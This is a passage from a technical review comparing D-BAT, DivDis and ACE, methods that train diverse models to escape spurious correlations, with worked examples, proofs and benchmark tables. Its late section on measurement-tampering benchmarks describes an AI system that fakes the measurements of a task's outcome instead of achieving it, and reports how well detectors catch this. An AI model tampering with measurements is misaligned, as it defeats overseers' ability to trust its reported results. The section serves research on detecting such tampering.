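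Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when it is easier to distinguish unlabelled inputs from training inputs than to learn a new feature. Suppose the unlabelled photographs came from a different camera that gave them a slight blue tint. The second model could classify untinted photographs by their background and give the opposite answer on tinted ones. It would fit every training label and contradict the first model on every unlabelled photograph, while still relying on grass and sand.

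D-BAT gives this solution the best possible score, whereas DivDis would penalise it because a head that reverses another's answers shares all its information. For D-BAT, the unlabelled data therefore have to look like the training data in every respect except how the features combine, which is hard to arrange for a feature nobody has identified.

Pagliardini and colleagues also tried generating the unlabelled inputs by altering training points slightly until the models disagreed. This worked on two-dimensional data but not for deep networks on images, where a tiny, meaningless change to the pixels is usually enough to make two models disagree.

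### Newer losses for disagreement

Rosenfeld and Garg criticised D-BAT's multi-class loss because it can be small even when the models agree. Suppose the first Office-Home model is certain that a picture shows a chair, while the second gives "chair" 2% and each of the other 64 classes about 1.5%. Both models predict "chair", but the agreement loss is only $-\log 0.98\approx0.02$. Rosenfeld and Garg proposed a replacement loss that produced more disagreement in their experiments.

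In December 2025, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that this replacement and another popular loss are inconsistent for more than two classes, meaning that minimising them can fail to give the best trade-off between fitting the training distribution and disagreeing on the new one, even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. Their counterexamples need inputs that occur under both distributions, so they don't apply if the unlabelled images are entirely unlike the training images. They note that D-BAT's own loss lacks a guarantee of consistency, but did not prove it inconsistent.

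The new loss is $-\log(1-p_2^{(y)})$, where $y$ is the first model's predicted class. When the first model is certain, this loss equals D-BAT's two-class loss, so it changes little for Waterbirds, Camelyon17 or the Dominoes datasets, which all have two classes. It could matter for Office-Home, which has more classes, although the new loss is also 0.02 in the chair example.

That example suggests a gap in the proof that the new loss is consistent. The proof treats a model as answering $y$ only if it gives $y$ more than half the probability, but with three or more classes a model can answer $y$ with less. If the disagreement term has 1.5 times the weight of the training term on some input, and both concern the same label $y$, the combined loss is lowest when the second model gives $y$ a probability of 40%. The model could then give two other classes 30% each and still answer $y$, although disagreeing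 would be better.

The new loss still did well in experiments. In almost 80% of 130 combinations of model and distribution shift, it found at least as much disagreement as Rosenfeld and Garg's loss. In a test that detects harmful shifts in heart-disease data with five severity levels, it raised the AUC from 0.821 to 0.908 with only ten target samples. Marchant and colleagues did not use it to train a diverse collection of models, so they did not test whether it would improve D-BAT's accuracy on new data.

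## Tests of DivDis and D-BAT under changed data and architectures

DivDis and D-BAT both beat ordinary training by wide margins on some datasets, but the researchers who proposed the methods chose the unlabelled data and the networks for those tests. Benoit and colleagues varied the data and the networks in work released in 2023 and presented at ICLR 2024. They ran each method with its original code and used oracle selection. These choices make the failures they found more convincing, because no selection rule can succeed if none of the trained models follows the intended rule.

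To compare only the two diversity terms, Benoit and colleagues added a variant, DivDis-Seq, which uses DivDis's mutual-information term but trains separate models in sequence, as D-BAT does.

### How often the rules conflict

Let $h^*$ be the intended rule and $h_{\mathrm{sp}}$ the spurious one. The mix rate of the unlabelled data $D_u$ is

$$m=\Pr_{x\sim D_u}\big[h^*(x)\neq h_{\mathrm{sp}}(x)\big].$$

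Benoit and colleagues use the spurious ratio, $1-m$, which is the share of unlabelled inputs on which the rules agree. At $m=0$, the unlabelled data have the same complete correlation as the training data. At $m=0.5$, the spurious rule is right half the time, and at $m=1$ it is always wrong. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) extends the mix rate to more than two rules by counting the inputs on which at least two of them differ. The "mix ratio" in Lee and colleagues' DivDis paper instead describes how far the labelled training data depart from a complete correlation.

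Suppose a first model classifies cows and camels by their background, and there are three candidates for the second model. One classifies by the animal. Another reverses the background rule, labelling grass photographs "camel" and sand photographs "cow". A third, the split rule, fits the training data, but when animal and background conflict, it classifies half of the photographs by the animal and the rest by the background. At mix rate 0.5, the unlabelled photographs contain all four combinations of animal and background in equal numbers. At mix rate 1, they contain only cows on sand and camels on grass, in equal numbers. The table compares each candidate with the first model.

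| Second model | Training accuracy | Disagreement, $m=0.5$ | Mutual information, $m=0.5$ | Disagreement, $m=1$ | Mutual information, $m=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal rule | 100% | 50% | 0 | 100% | 0.69 |
| Reversed background rule | 0% | 100% | 0.69 | 100% | 0.69 |
| Split rule | 100% | 25% | 0.13 | 50% | 0 |

DivDis minimises mutual information, so it favours the animal rule at mix rate 0.5 and the split rule at mix rate 1. D-BAT maximises disagreement. At mix rate 0.5, its diversity term favours the reversed background rule, even though that rule gets every training photograph wrong. At mix rate 1, the animal rule and the reversed background rule score equally on the diversity term, and D-BAT favours the animal rule because it fits the training labels.

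D-BAT has an unusual advantage at mix rate 1, because contradicting the background rule gives the correct label for every unlabelled photograph. Its diversity term therefore has the same effect as training on correctly labelled target data.

### A proof with straight lines

Benoit and colleagues proved a version of this result for points in a square, where every model is a straight line through the centre and the first model follows the spurious rule. DivDis-Seq finds the true boundary at mix rate 0.5. At higher mix rates, its line has to rotate away from the true boundary so that the two models still agree on half the unlabelled points. The angle between its line and the true boundary is

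$$\arctan\frac{2m-1}{m}.$$

On test data with a mix rate of 0.5, this gives an accuracy of $\tfrac12+\tfrac{1}{4m}$, which falls from 100% at $m=0.5$ to 83% at $m=0.75$ and 75% at $m=1$. The proof doesn't cover the original DivDis, whose heads influence each other during training. In experiments on the same task, DivDis found both the true and the spurious rule at mix rate 0.5 but didn't find the true rule at mix rate 1.

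The argument about D-BAT at mix rate 0.5 is weaker. It assumes that models give probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, so agreeing with the first model on even one unlabelled point gives an infinite penalty. Benoit and colleagues conclude that the second model reverses the spurious rule whatever the weight $\alpha$ on the diversity term. But with the usual logarithmic loss, getting a training example wrong also gives an infinite penalty, so the assumption doesn't determine whether the diversity term or the training loss dominates.

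With less extreme probabilities, the answer depends on $\alpha$. Suppose the second model can treat the four kinds of photograph separately, and let $p$ be the probability it gives to "cow" for a cow on grass. Such photographs make up half of the training set and a quarter of the unlabelled set. If the first model is certain of "cow" and both losses are averages, the terms that depend on $p$ are

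$$-\tfrac12\log p-\tfrac{\alpha}{4}\log(1-p),$$

and their sum is lowest at $p=2/(2+\alpha)$. The second model therefore keeps the correct answer if $\alpha<2$. It still contradicts the first model on cows on sand and camels on grass, so it follows the animal rule throughout. In principle, then, D-BAT can succeed at mix rate 0.5 with a small weight.

### Mix rates in images

In practice a smaller weight did not help. Benoit and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on images that paired a 0 with a car or a 1 with a truck. They varied the share of unlabelled images that broke this pairing, called the mix rate, then tested the models on randomly paired images. D-BAT was most accurate at a mix rate of 1 and DivDis at 0.5, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points away from these values. As the mix rate approached zero, both methods fell to chance accuracy, because the unlabelled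 images no longer distinguished classifying by digit from classifying by vehicle. The pattern was the same when coats and dresses replaced the vehicles.

Larger values of $\alpha$ generally gave better accuracy, and choosing the best $\alpha$ separately for each mix rate did not change the pattern. One possible reason is that a weight small enough to preserve the training answers is too small to overcome the simplicity bias. The calculation above leaves out that bias because it assumes the model can answer each kind of photograph independently.

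The effect was much smaller on photographs of celebrities. In this version of CelebA-CC the task is to recognise hair colour, and gender predicts every training label. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Mix rate of the unlabelled photographs | D-BAT | DivDis-Seq |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.6 | 73.2 |
| 0.5 | 82.8 | 86.1 |
| 1 | 84.6 | 84.8 |

Each method does best at the mix rate the theory predicts, but using the other method's best mix rate lowers its average accuracy by less than 2 points. Even at mix rate 1, DivDis-Seq does as well as D-BAT. Having some photographs that break the correlation matters far more than having the ideal share of them, although accuracy in the worst group could change more than the average does.

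Daniels and colleagues later repeated the comparison on six image and text datasets with complete spurious correlations, using mix rates from 0.1 to 1. They measured how well each collection covered both the intended and the spurious rule. DivDis again did best at 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, and each did worse as the mix rate moved away from its best value. D-BAT's median result was low at every mix rate. Daniels and colleagues think this is because some of the datasets have two rules of similar simplicity, so ordinary training doesn't give D-BAT a first model that clearly follows one of them.

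The DivDis loss rewards independence, so its ideal mix rate can differ from 0.5. If 80% of the animals in the unlabelled photographs are cows, 80% of the backgrounds are grass and the two are independent, then animal and background conflict in $0.8\times0.2+0.2\times0.8=32\%$ of the photographs. At this mix rate of 0.32, the mutual information between the two rules is zero.

Benoit and colleagues suggest estimating the mix rate and combining the two losses accordingly, or collecting unlabelled data with a suitable mix rate. Both are difficult if nobody has identified the spurious feature. Daniels and colleagues' method, ACE, needs only a lower bound on the mix rate.

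### Diverse models that are all wrong

Even with suitable unlabelled data, making models differ doesn't guarantee that one of them will be right. Suppose two OOD inputs both have the true label 1, and the training data don't constrain how a model labels them. Three models label the pair $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$. The first two disagree on both inputs, and the third agrees with each of them on one, so every pair of models agrees on at most half the inputs, which is as little agreement as DivDis requires. But the first two models are each right on only one input and the third is wrong on both, so none of them does better than guessing.

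The example extends to more inputs by repeated doubling, starting with all four labellings of two inputs, including the true one. Each labelling $w$ gives two labellings of four inputs, one that repeats $w$ and one that follows $w$ with its opposite. Any two of the eight new labellings again agree on at most half the inputs. One of the eight is the true labelling, and the other seven are diverse but no better than chance. Further doubling gives $2N-1$ such models for $N$ inputs, so 1,024 inputs allow 2,047.

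Benoit and colleagues state this for any $N$, but the construction works only for certain sizes, such as powers of two. With three inputs, there are at most three such labellings, not the five the formula gives. They also prove a version for more than two classes when the number of classes is prime. Although the formula does not hold for every $N$, even a very large collection can satisfy the diversity requirement without containing a useful model.

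In the DivDis paper, Lee and colleagues trained 20 linear heads on points in a plane and found that together they covered the range of straight lines that fit the training data. They concluded that enough heads could cover the near-optimal set. But a line in a plane can vary in only a few ways. If a neural network can give any labels to the OOD inputs, 100 inputs with two classes have $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible labellings, far too many for any practical number of heads to cover.

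The result shows that bad collections exist, but it doesn't show that training will produce them. A network's architecture, its pretraining and gradient descent make it more likely to learn some labellings than others. This tendency is called its inductive bias, and the simplicity bias is one example. Diversity training relies on inductive bias to lead at least one model to the intended rule.

Benoit and colleagues tested how natural the rules found by D-BAT and DivDis are for a network to learn. They trained two copies of a network on the same labels from different starting weights and measured how often the copies agreed on unseen images. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, the copies agreed 83% of the time when trained on the true labels and 63% when the labels of the OOD images were random. They agreed 82% of the time on the rule from D-BAT and 81% on the rule from DivDis. Both methods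 had therefore found consistent rules, but mostly the wrong ones, since accuracy was only 60.1% for D-BAT and 57.3% for DivDis.

Pretraining improved the results of both methods on Waterbirds. With a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, worst-group accuracy was 25.3% for D-BAT's second model and 28.9% for the better DivDis head. Starting from ImageNet weights raised these to 59.1% and 81.3%. Agreement between copies was high with or without pretraining, so networks could learn the rules consistently in both cases, but one of the rules was close to the intended one only with pretraining.

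### Ten networks

Benoit and colleagues then ran both methods with ten combinations of architecture and pretraining. Of those in the table, half use ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, and half use ResNet-50. Some pretraining methods use ImageNet's labels, and others use only its images. Among the latter, MAE trains a network to fill in hidden parts of an image, while DINO and MoCo-v2 train it to produce matching features for altered copies of the same image. Scores are average accuracy on Office-Home and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC, in per cent. D-BAT's scores come from its second model.

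| Network and pretraining | Office-Home: ERM | Office-Home: D-BAT | Office-Home: DivDis | Waterbirds-CC: ERM | Waterbirds-CC: D-BAT | Waterbirds-CC: DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, labels | 75.9 | 79.2 | 70.7 | 33.1 | 57.2 | 22.7 |
| ViT-B/16, MAE | 61.2 | 61.9 | 47.9 | 11.9 | 55.5 | 38.9 |
| ViT-B/16, DINO | 55.5 | 61.6 | 10.3 | 9.2 | 47.6 | 11.2 |
| ResNet-50, labels | 58.3 | 58.2 | 55.9 | 30.1 | 67.7 | 70.5 |
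| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 25.2 | 27.1 | 28.3 | 35.6 | 36.1 | 49.4 |
| ResNet-50, none | 10.4 | 9.5 | 7.0 | 8.6 | 15.0 | 25.0 |

For each method and dataset, the best network beat the second-best by about 10 to 20 points. The vision transformer pretrained with labels was best on Office-Home, and the ResNet-50 pretrained with labels was best on Waterbirds-CC. The original DivDis and D-BAT papers also used a ResNet-50 pretrained with labels, so their Waterbirds results came from a particularly favourable choice of network.

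On Office-Home, the gap is weak evidence about diversity training, because ERM also has a gap of nearly 15 points between its best and second-best networks. With ERM's best network, D-BAT improves on ERM by only 3.3 points, and DivDis does worse than ERM with both networks pretrained on labels. Choosing a good network would therefore help much more on this dataset than adding either diversity term.

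Waterbirds-CC is a better test because it has a complete spurious correlation. With the ResNet-50 pretrained on labels, D-BAT scores 38 points higher than ERM and DivDis scores 40 points higher. With a vision transformer also pretrained on labels, D-BAT still scores 24 points higher than ERM, but DivDis scores 10 points lower. A network's score under ERM doesn't predict whether diversity will help. MoCo-v2 has the best ERM score and gains almost nothing from D-BAT, while MAE has one of the lowest and gains 44 points.

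ImageNet accuracy was no better at predicting which pretrained network would work well with a diversity method. The network pretrained with MAE had the highest ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning but was never the best choice for either method. The network pretrained with DINO ranked third on ImageNet and failed with DivDis on both datasets.

Some of these failures may be due to the experimental setup rather than an unsuitable inductive bias. With DINO pretraining, DivDis scored 10.3% on Office-Home, where ERM with the same network scored 55.5%. A gap that large looks more like a failure to train than a sign that DivDis found another plausible rule. Benoit and colleagues tuned the diversity weight but used the same learning rate for all the networks, which may not have suited the transformers. They also turned off the random image changes that DivDis normally uses and got their copy of Waterbirds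 from a different source. These differences may explain why DivDis's best score on Waterbirds-CC was 70.5% rather than the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported.

### More models

A collection of two models can miss the intended rule, so Benoit and colleagues tested whether training more models could make up for a worse network. They used the second-best network for each method and dataset. The table gives the accuracy of the best model in each collection, in per cent, and the last column gives the score that two models reached with the best network.

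| Method and dataset | 2 models | 3 models | 4 models | 5 models | Best network, 2 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT, Waterbirds-CC | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 | 67.7 |
| DivDis, Waterbirds-CC | 49.4 | 51.7 | 49.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| D-BAT, Office-Home | 61.9 | 62.6 | 62.6 | 62.6 | 79.2 |
| DivDis, Office-Home | 55.9 | 54.6 | 53.6 | 53.1 | 70.7 |

D-BAT's score under oracle selection can't fall as models are added, because the earlier models can still be selected. On Waterbirds-CC, its third, fourth and fifth models scored about 45%, well below the second.

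D-BAT's loss gives one reason for this. Suppose the first two models are certain about an unlabelled bird and give it opposite labels. A third model has to agree with one of them, since there are only two classes. If it gives one class a probability of $p$, its average agreement loss with the first two is

$$-\tfrac12\log\big(p(1-p)\big),$$

which is lowest at $p=0.5$. The diversity term therefore pushes the third model to be undecided on the inputs where the first two conflict, instead of pushing it towards a new rule. This doesn't explain the result on Office-Home, where 65 classes leave plenty of room for a third answer.

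Benoit and colleagues trained DivDis with up to 64 heads on Waterbirds-CC, and worst-group accuracy fell as the number of heads grew. Having more heads to choose from should raise the best score under oracle selection, so the heads themselves must have become worse. They suspect the cause is that DivDis averages its penalty over all pairs of heads. With 64 heads there are 2,016 pairs, so each pair has very little influence on training. They suggest penalising the most similar pair instead. Testing D-BAT with that many models would have taken too much compute, because each one is a complete network.

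Waterbirds-CC has only one known spurious feature and one intended one, so these results don't rule out a benefit from larger collections on data with more competing features. Larger collections did help on one such dataset, Teney and colleagues' four-block collages.

### Unlabelled data that reverse which network works

The best network also depends on the unlabelled data. To show this, Benoit and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simpler network with no special structure for images. The intended task was to separate five CIFAR-10 classes, such as airplanes and cats, from the other five.

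They also used two artificial binary labellings of the same images, which Atanov and others had found by searching for labellings that networks learn consistently. An MLP learns one of them more readily than the intended task, and a ResNet-18 learns the other more readily. The training set contained only the roughly 12,000 images on which both artificial labellings matched the true labels. Ordinary training on these images should therefore lead each network to the spurious labelling it learns more readily.

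About 24,000 other images served as unlabelled data, in one of two versions. In the first, the MLP's preferred rule was always wrong and the ResNet's was right half the time. In the second, the roles were reversed. The training images were the same in both versions. The table gives D-BAT's accuracy in per cent on held-out images from the same distribution as the unlabelled data.

| Rule that is always wrong on the unlabelled images | MLP | ResNet-18 |
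|---|---|---|
| The MLP's preferred rule | 89.2 | 56.7 |
| The ResNet's preferred rule | 55.4 | 77.0 |

D-BAT works well when its first model is wrong about every unlabelled image, and barely beats chance when the first model is right about half of them. Different networks can rely on different spurious features, so the relevant mix rate depends on the network as well as the dataset. A mix rate measured for one known feature, such as the background, may be irrelevant if the first model relies on another feature.

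The reversal was weaker when a vision transformer replaced the MLP. With the data that suited the transformer, it scored 76.4% and the ResNet-18 scored 58.1%. With the data that suited the ResNet-18, the transformer scored 68.1% and the ResNet-18 scored 79.0%. When Benoit and colleagues gradually changed one version of the unlabelled data into the other for the MLP and the ResNet-18, the advantage shifted steadily from one network to the other.

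When the MLP's preferred rule is wrong on every unlabelled image, it is also wrong on every test image, so a model could score highly by reversing that rule without recognising the classes. The training labels discourage this, but a test set with a mix rate of one half would have been a stricter check. Benoit and colleagues also built the data around each network's known preferences, so the experiment shows that the best network can change with the unlabelled data, but not how often this happens in practice.

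They ran this experiment only with D-BAT. They expect DivDis to show a similar dependence, but it trains its heads together, which makes it harder to build data around the rule a first model will learn. In their other experiments they also used images, apart from the points in a square, and described the unlabelled data only by how often the two rules agreed. Two sets of unlabelled data with the same mix rate could give very different results if one is easier to tell apart from the training images, a weakness that *Agree to Disagree* acknowledges.

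## Disagreeing only on the most contested inputs (ACE)

DivDis and D-BAT both apply their diversity terms to every unlabelled image. Benoit and colleagues found that each works best at a different mix rate. In September 2025 Daniels and colleagues proposed ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), which needs only a lower bound on the mix rate. ACE finds the target inputs on which two heads already disagree most, trains the heads to disagree confidently on those, and ignores the rest.

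### The loss for two heads

The heads share a feature extractor and both learn the labels of the training set. On a target input $x$ they can disagree in two ways: head 1 answers 0 and head 2 answers 1, or the reverse. With $p_i(y\mid x)$ for the probability that head $i$ gives to label $y$, ACE scores each input for both:

$$s_{01}(x)=p_1(0\mid x)\,p_2(1\mid x),\qquad s_{10}(x)=p_1(1\mid x)\,p_2(0\mid x).$$

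The user assumes that at least a share $\bar r_{01}$ of the target inputs have the first pair of labels under the two rules, and at least a share $\bar r_{10}$ have the second. In a batch of $N$ target inputs, let $T_{01}$ be the $\lfloor N\bar r_{01}\rfloor$ inputs with the highest $s_{01}$, and define $T_{10}$ in the same way. In the simplified form that Daniels and colleagues use for their proofs, the loss is

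$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ACE}}=-\frac1N\left(\sum_{x\in T_{01}}\log s_{01}(x)+\sum_{x\in T_{10}}\log s_{10}(x)\right).$$

Since $-\log s_{01}=-\log p_1(0)-\log p_2(1)$, this loss is the ordinary classification loss for inputs labelled 0 for head 1 and 1 for head 2. These are pseudo-labels, which ACE infers from the heads' own predictions. Training adds this loss, multiplied by a weight, to the heads' losses on the labelled examples.

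Pseudo-labels can reinforce early mistakes, because at first the heads differ only by chance. ACE therefore starts with a bound of zero and raises it by the same amount after each epoch, so the heads first learn from the few inputs they disagree on most.

### A batch of ten photographs

Suppose a target batch contains ten photographs: three of cows on grass, three of camels on sand, two of cows on sand and two of camels on grass. The animal and background rules conflict on the last four, so the mix rate is 0.4. Partway through training, head 1 has begun to respond to the animal, while head 2 mostly follows the background. The last two columns give each photograph's score for the two ways the heads can disagree, with head 1's answer first.

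| Photograph | Head 1, "cow" | Head 2, "cow" | Cow / camel | Camel / cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cow on grass | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 2. Cow on grass | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3. Cow on grass | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 4. Camel on sand | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 5. Camel on sand | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 6. Camel on sand | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 7. Cow on sand | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
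| 8. Cow on sand | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| 9. Camel on grass | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| 10. Camel on grass | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.34 |

If the bound is 0.2 and is split evenly between the two columns, ACE takes one photograph from each. Photograph 7 has the highest cow/camel score, so the loss pushes head 1 towards "cow" and head 2 towards "camel". For photograph 9, it pushes each head towards the opposite label. The two photographs add $-\log0.48\approx0.73$ and $-\log0.52\approx0.65$ to the sum, and the other eight add nothing. Both updates move head 1 towards the animal rule and head 2 towards the background rule. Head 1 still gets photograph 10 wrong, but the updates should help there too, because photograph 10 resembles photograph 9.

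When the bound reaches 0.4, ACE takes two photographs from each column, and these four are exactly the contested ones. At 0.6 it has to take three from each, and the third in the camel/cow column is photograph 3, an ordinary cow on grass. The loss would then push head 1 to classify it as a camel, although cows on grass are labelled as cows in the training data.

### Why it might work better

Daniels and colleagues claim three advantages for ACE. One is that it places decision boundaries where there are few data points. On a selected input, two undecided heads have a loss of $-\log0.25\approx1.39$, which falls to zero only when both become certain. A boundary through a dense cluster would leave the heads uncertain on many inputs, so training tends to move it into a gap. That helps if the classes form separate clusters. They made sure of this in one of their test datasets, which consists of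 points on a two-dimensional grid, by replacing the evenly spread points of the original DivDis version with four tight clusters.

Another claimed advantage of ACE is that both heads can train together stably. D-BAT trains its models one after the other, so if the first learns a mixture of two rules, the second learns to contradict that mixture. ACE's loss also doesn't force the heads to disagree on photographs where they would otherwise agree, as long as the bound is low enough.

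ACE's remaining advantage is that its loss favours the correct pair of rules at more mix rates. Daniels and colleagues proved that this pair reaches the lowest possible loss, zero, whenever neither bound exceeds the true share of inputs of its kind. The correct pair minimises the mutual-information term in DivDis at only one mix rate, which depends on how common the labels are, and minimises D-BAT's term only at a mix rate of 1.

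This guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because other pairs of rules can also reach zero loss. Daniels and colleagues note that plain ERM, which has no diversity term, trivially passes the same test. With a bound of 0.2 in the example above, two heads could both follow the background on every photograph except 7 and 9 and still have zero loss, even though head 1 would be wrong about photographs 8 and 10. A low bound is safe but gives little information about the intended rule, and raising it to give more risks making it false.

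The proof also doesn't account for small batches. In the image experiments, each batch had 64 target images. If the true mix rate and the bound are both 0.1, ACE selects six images per batch when it counts both kinds of conflict together. But about 37% of random batches would contain fewer than six contested images, so ACE would sometimes push the heads apart on uncontested images even with a correct bound.

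### Six datasets and five mix rates

The main comparison used six datasets with complete spurious correlations:

- the clustered points on a grid
- digits joined to clothes
- digits joined to cars or trucks
- Waterbirds-CC
- the hair-colour version of CelebA-CC
- a two-class version of MultiNLI-CC

Daniels and colleagues tested target data with mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, using three random seeds at each rate. They ran ACE with final bounds of 0.1 and 0.5 (ACE 0.1 and ACE 0.5). They scored the gain over ERM in how well the two heads together matched both the intended and the spurious rule.

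ACE beat the older methods when its bound held and was fairly close to the true mix rate. This favours ACE 0.1 at low mix rates and ACE 0.5 at mix rates of a half or more. The bound of 0.1 also holds at higher rates, but ACE 0.1 then uses little of the available information. At a mix rate of 1, it pushes the heads to disagree on only a tenth of the images, although the rules conflict on all of them. ACE 0.5 has the opposite problem at a mix rate of 0.1, where it eventually pushes the heads to disagree on half the images, although the rules conflict on only a tenth.

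Raising the bound gradually made a large difference to ACE 0.5 at low mix rates, but only a modest one to ACE 0.1. This is probably because the bound for ACE 0.5 is below the true mix rate in the early epochs, so early stopping can keep a version of the model from before the bound became too high.

DivDis did best at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1. On Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, DivDis matched the intended rule better than the spurious one, which lowers its score here but would suit someone who only wanted the intended rule. On those two datasets and MultiNLI-CC, ACE 0.5 roughly matched or beat the other methods on worst-group accuracy for the intended rule across the mix rates, including the low rates at which its bound is false.

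The comparison disadvantages some methods more than others. D-BAT needs separate networks, so Daniels and colleagues gave each of its models half the batch size and half the epochs. They also tuned the weight of each method's diversity term at the datasets' default mix rates, mostly near 0.5, and then kept it fixed. D-BAT's loss assumes a mix rate of 1, so its best weight may well have been different at that rate, although they had found little variation in early experiments.

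The test on CelebA-CC, however, favoured DivDis. In this dataset, 98% of the conflicts between the two rules are of the same kind. Raising the mix rate therefore also changes how common each label is, and with it the mix rate at which the rules are statistically independent. When the mix rate is 0.75, the rate needed for independence is also 0.75, and when the mix rate is 1, it is 0.96. DivDis's assumption that the rules are independent is therefore nearly true even at high mix rates, unlike on the balanced datasets.

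The same imbalance creates a problem for ACE. If 49% of the target images have one kind of conflict and 1% have the other, a total bound of 10% is far below the true mix rate of 50%. But splitting that bound evenly assumes that at least 5% of the images have each kind, which is false for the rarer one. Daniels and colleagues therefore used a single combined bound for the three realistic datasets and separate bounds for the three artificial ones. Results were worse on both groups when they swapped the two versions. Someone with unlabelled data and an unidentified spurious feature wouldn't know which version to use.

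### Waterbirds with exceptions

Daniels and colleagues also tested the methods on the original Waterbirds, where 5% of the training images contradict the background rule. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the spread across runs.

| Method | Bird type, worst group | Bird type, average | Background, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE 0.5 | 70.9 ± 2.3 | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 90.7 ± 1.1 |
| DivDis | 67.7 ± 8.1 | 91.0 ± 3.2 | 72.9 ± 1.3 |
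| ACE 0.1 | 53.9 ± 12.8 | 88.9 ± 1.3 | 74.0 ± 3.6 |
| ERM | 51.1 ± 10.2 | 84.7 ± 2.9 | 63.1 ± 2.9 |
| D-BAT | 33.1 ± 23.4 | 60.2 ± 19.4 | 68.7 ± 1.5 |

ACE 0.5 has the highest worst-group accuracy, but its 3.2-point lead over DivDis is well within DivDis's spread. Its advantage is clearer in the other head, which correctly identifies the background 90.7% of the time, compared with 72.9% for DivDis, so its two heads separate the rules more cleanly. ACE 0.1 barely improves on ERM in the worst group, which suggests that a method with a very conservative bound can gain little from the target data.

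None of these worst-group scores is high for this dataset, as Lee and colleagues and Sagawa and colleagues had both reported more than 80%. The networks and training settings differed between the studies, so these scores can only be used to compare methods within this experiment.

D-BAT's result is surprisingly bad, since Pagliardini and colleagues reported 88.7% average accuracy on the same dataset. Part of the reason may be the weight on its disagreement term, which Daniels and colleagues set to 0.15 for Waterbirds. They noted that the original experiments used weights between 0.0001 and 0.01.

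A further experiment supports their explanation that D-BAT needs a first model with a clean rule. They trained one head on background labels instead of bird labels. D-BAT's average accuracy on bird type rose from 60.2% to 89.6%, and its worst-group accuracy from 33.1% to 50.3%. Worst-group accuracy hardly changed for DivDis and ACE 0.1, but rose to 75.6% for ACE 0.5. But if someone can label the spurious feature, the training set is no longer underspecified in the usual sense, because they can use those labels to find the 5% of images that are exceptions, which are the ones that matter.

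### Estimating the bound

Nobody can count the inputs on which two unknown rules conflict, so Daniels and colleagues tried to estimate the bound from the data. They trained ACE with many bounds and compared the validation losses, which combine the loss on held-out labelled images with the disagreement loss on unlabelled target images.

The disagreement loss is an average over the selected inputs of each kind, so it should stay about the same until the bound exceeds the true mix rate. Suppose two trained heads assign 99% probability to their top labels. Each contested photograph in the batch of ten then has a loss of about 0.02. If ACE has to include a cow on grass that both heads label as a cow, that photograph's loss is about 4.6, and the average for its group of three jumps to about 1.6. The best estimate of the mix rate is the highest bound before the jump.

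This worked very well on the artificial images and moderately well on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, where the rise in loss was less distinct. Choosing the bound still requires deciding how large a rise is too large. Daniels and colleagues chose the highest bound with a loss in the lowest 20th percentile. They call this threshold ad hoc because they picked it knowing the true mix rates and test results. It may not suit other datasets or networks, and finding the bound takes many training runs.

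The validation loss also helped in choosing between versions of the same model. It tracked test accuracy almost perfectly for ACE, but how closely it did so for DivDis and D-BAT depended on the mix rate. When the loss was measured on labelled data alone, ACE versions with a lower loss tended to have a higher test error, and the loss did not predict test error for DivDis. This is evidence against Lee and colleagues' advice to tune DivDis on data from the training distribution.

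### Detecting false measurements

Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE to language models. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) had introduced four text datasets for studying a possible failure of AI oversight. An AI system performs a task, and several measurements indicate whether the desired outcome occurred. The system might manipulate the measurements instead of achieving the outcome, so a detector has to tell real successes from fake ones.

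The measurements are always accurate in the trusted training examples, so the rules "the outcome occurred" and "all the measurements are positive" fit the labels equally well. The spurious correlation is therefore complete. The two rules give different answers only in the untrusted examples, about 10% of which are fake successes. ACE used the untrusted examples as unlabelled target data and ignored their measurements.

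This task removes the difficulty of choosing the right head, which remains with the image datasets. The system never tampers when the outcome is good, so the rules can conflict only when the measurements are positive and the outcome is bad. ACE can therefore use only the half of its loss that covers this case. The right head can then be chosen without target labels, because it is the one that learns to answer "no" on contested examples.

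The experiments covered two of the four datasets, Diamond in a Vault and Generated Stories, with language models of about 350 million and 1 billion parameters and eight random seeds. ACE 0.1 scored higher than DivDis on both, especially on Generated Stories, and DivDis scored higher than two simple baselines. The best results came from an existing method that trains a classifier to separate untrusted examples with conflicting measurements from trusted examples. Its AUC was 0.961 on Generated Stories and 0.985 on Diamond in a Vault, where ACE came within one percentage point of it.

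The winning method uses more information than ACE, because it looks for cases where the tampering partly failed and left the measurements inconsistent. ACE could therefore be useful against a system that tampers too well to leave such inconsistencies. The test doesn't show this, because its datasets contain failed attempts. The assumed bound of 0.1 also happened to match the true share of fake successes. The untrusted examples are harder than the trusted ones, so the heads can disagree for reasons other than tampering.

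### Disagreement over irrelevant features

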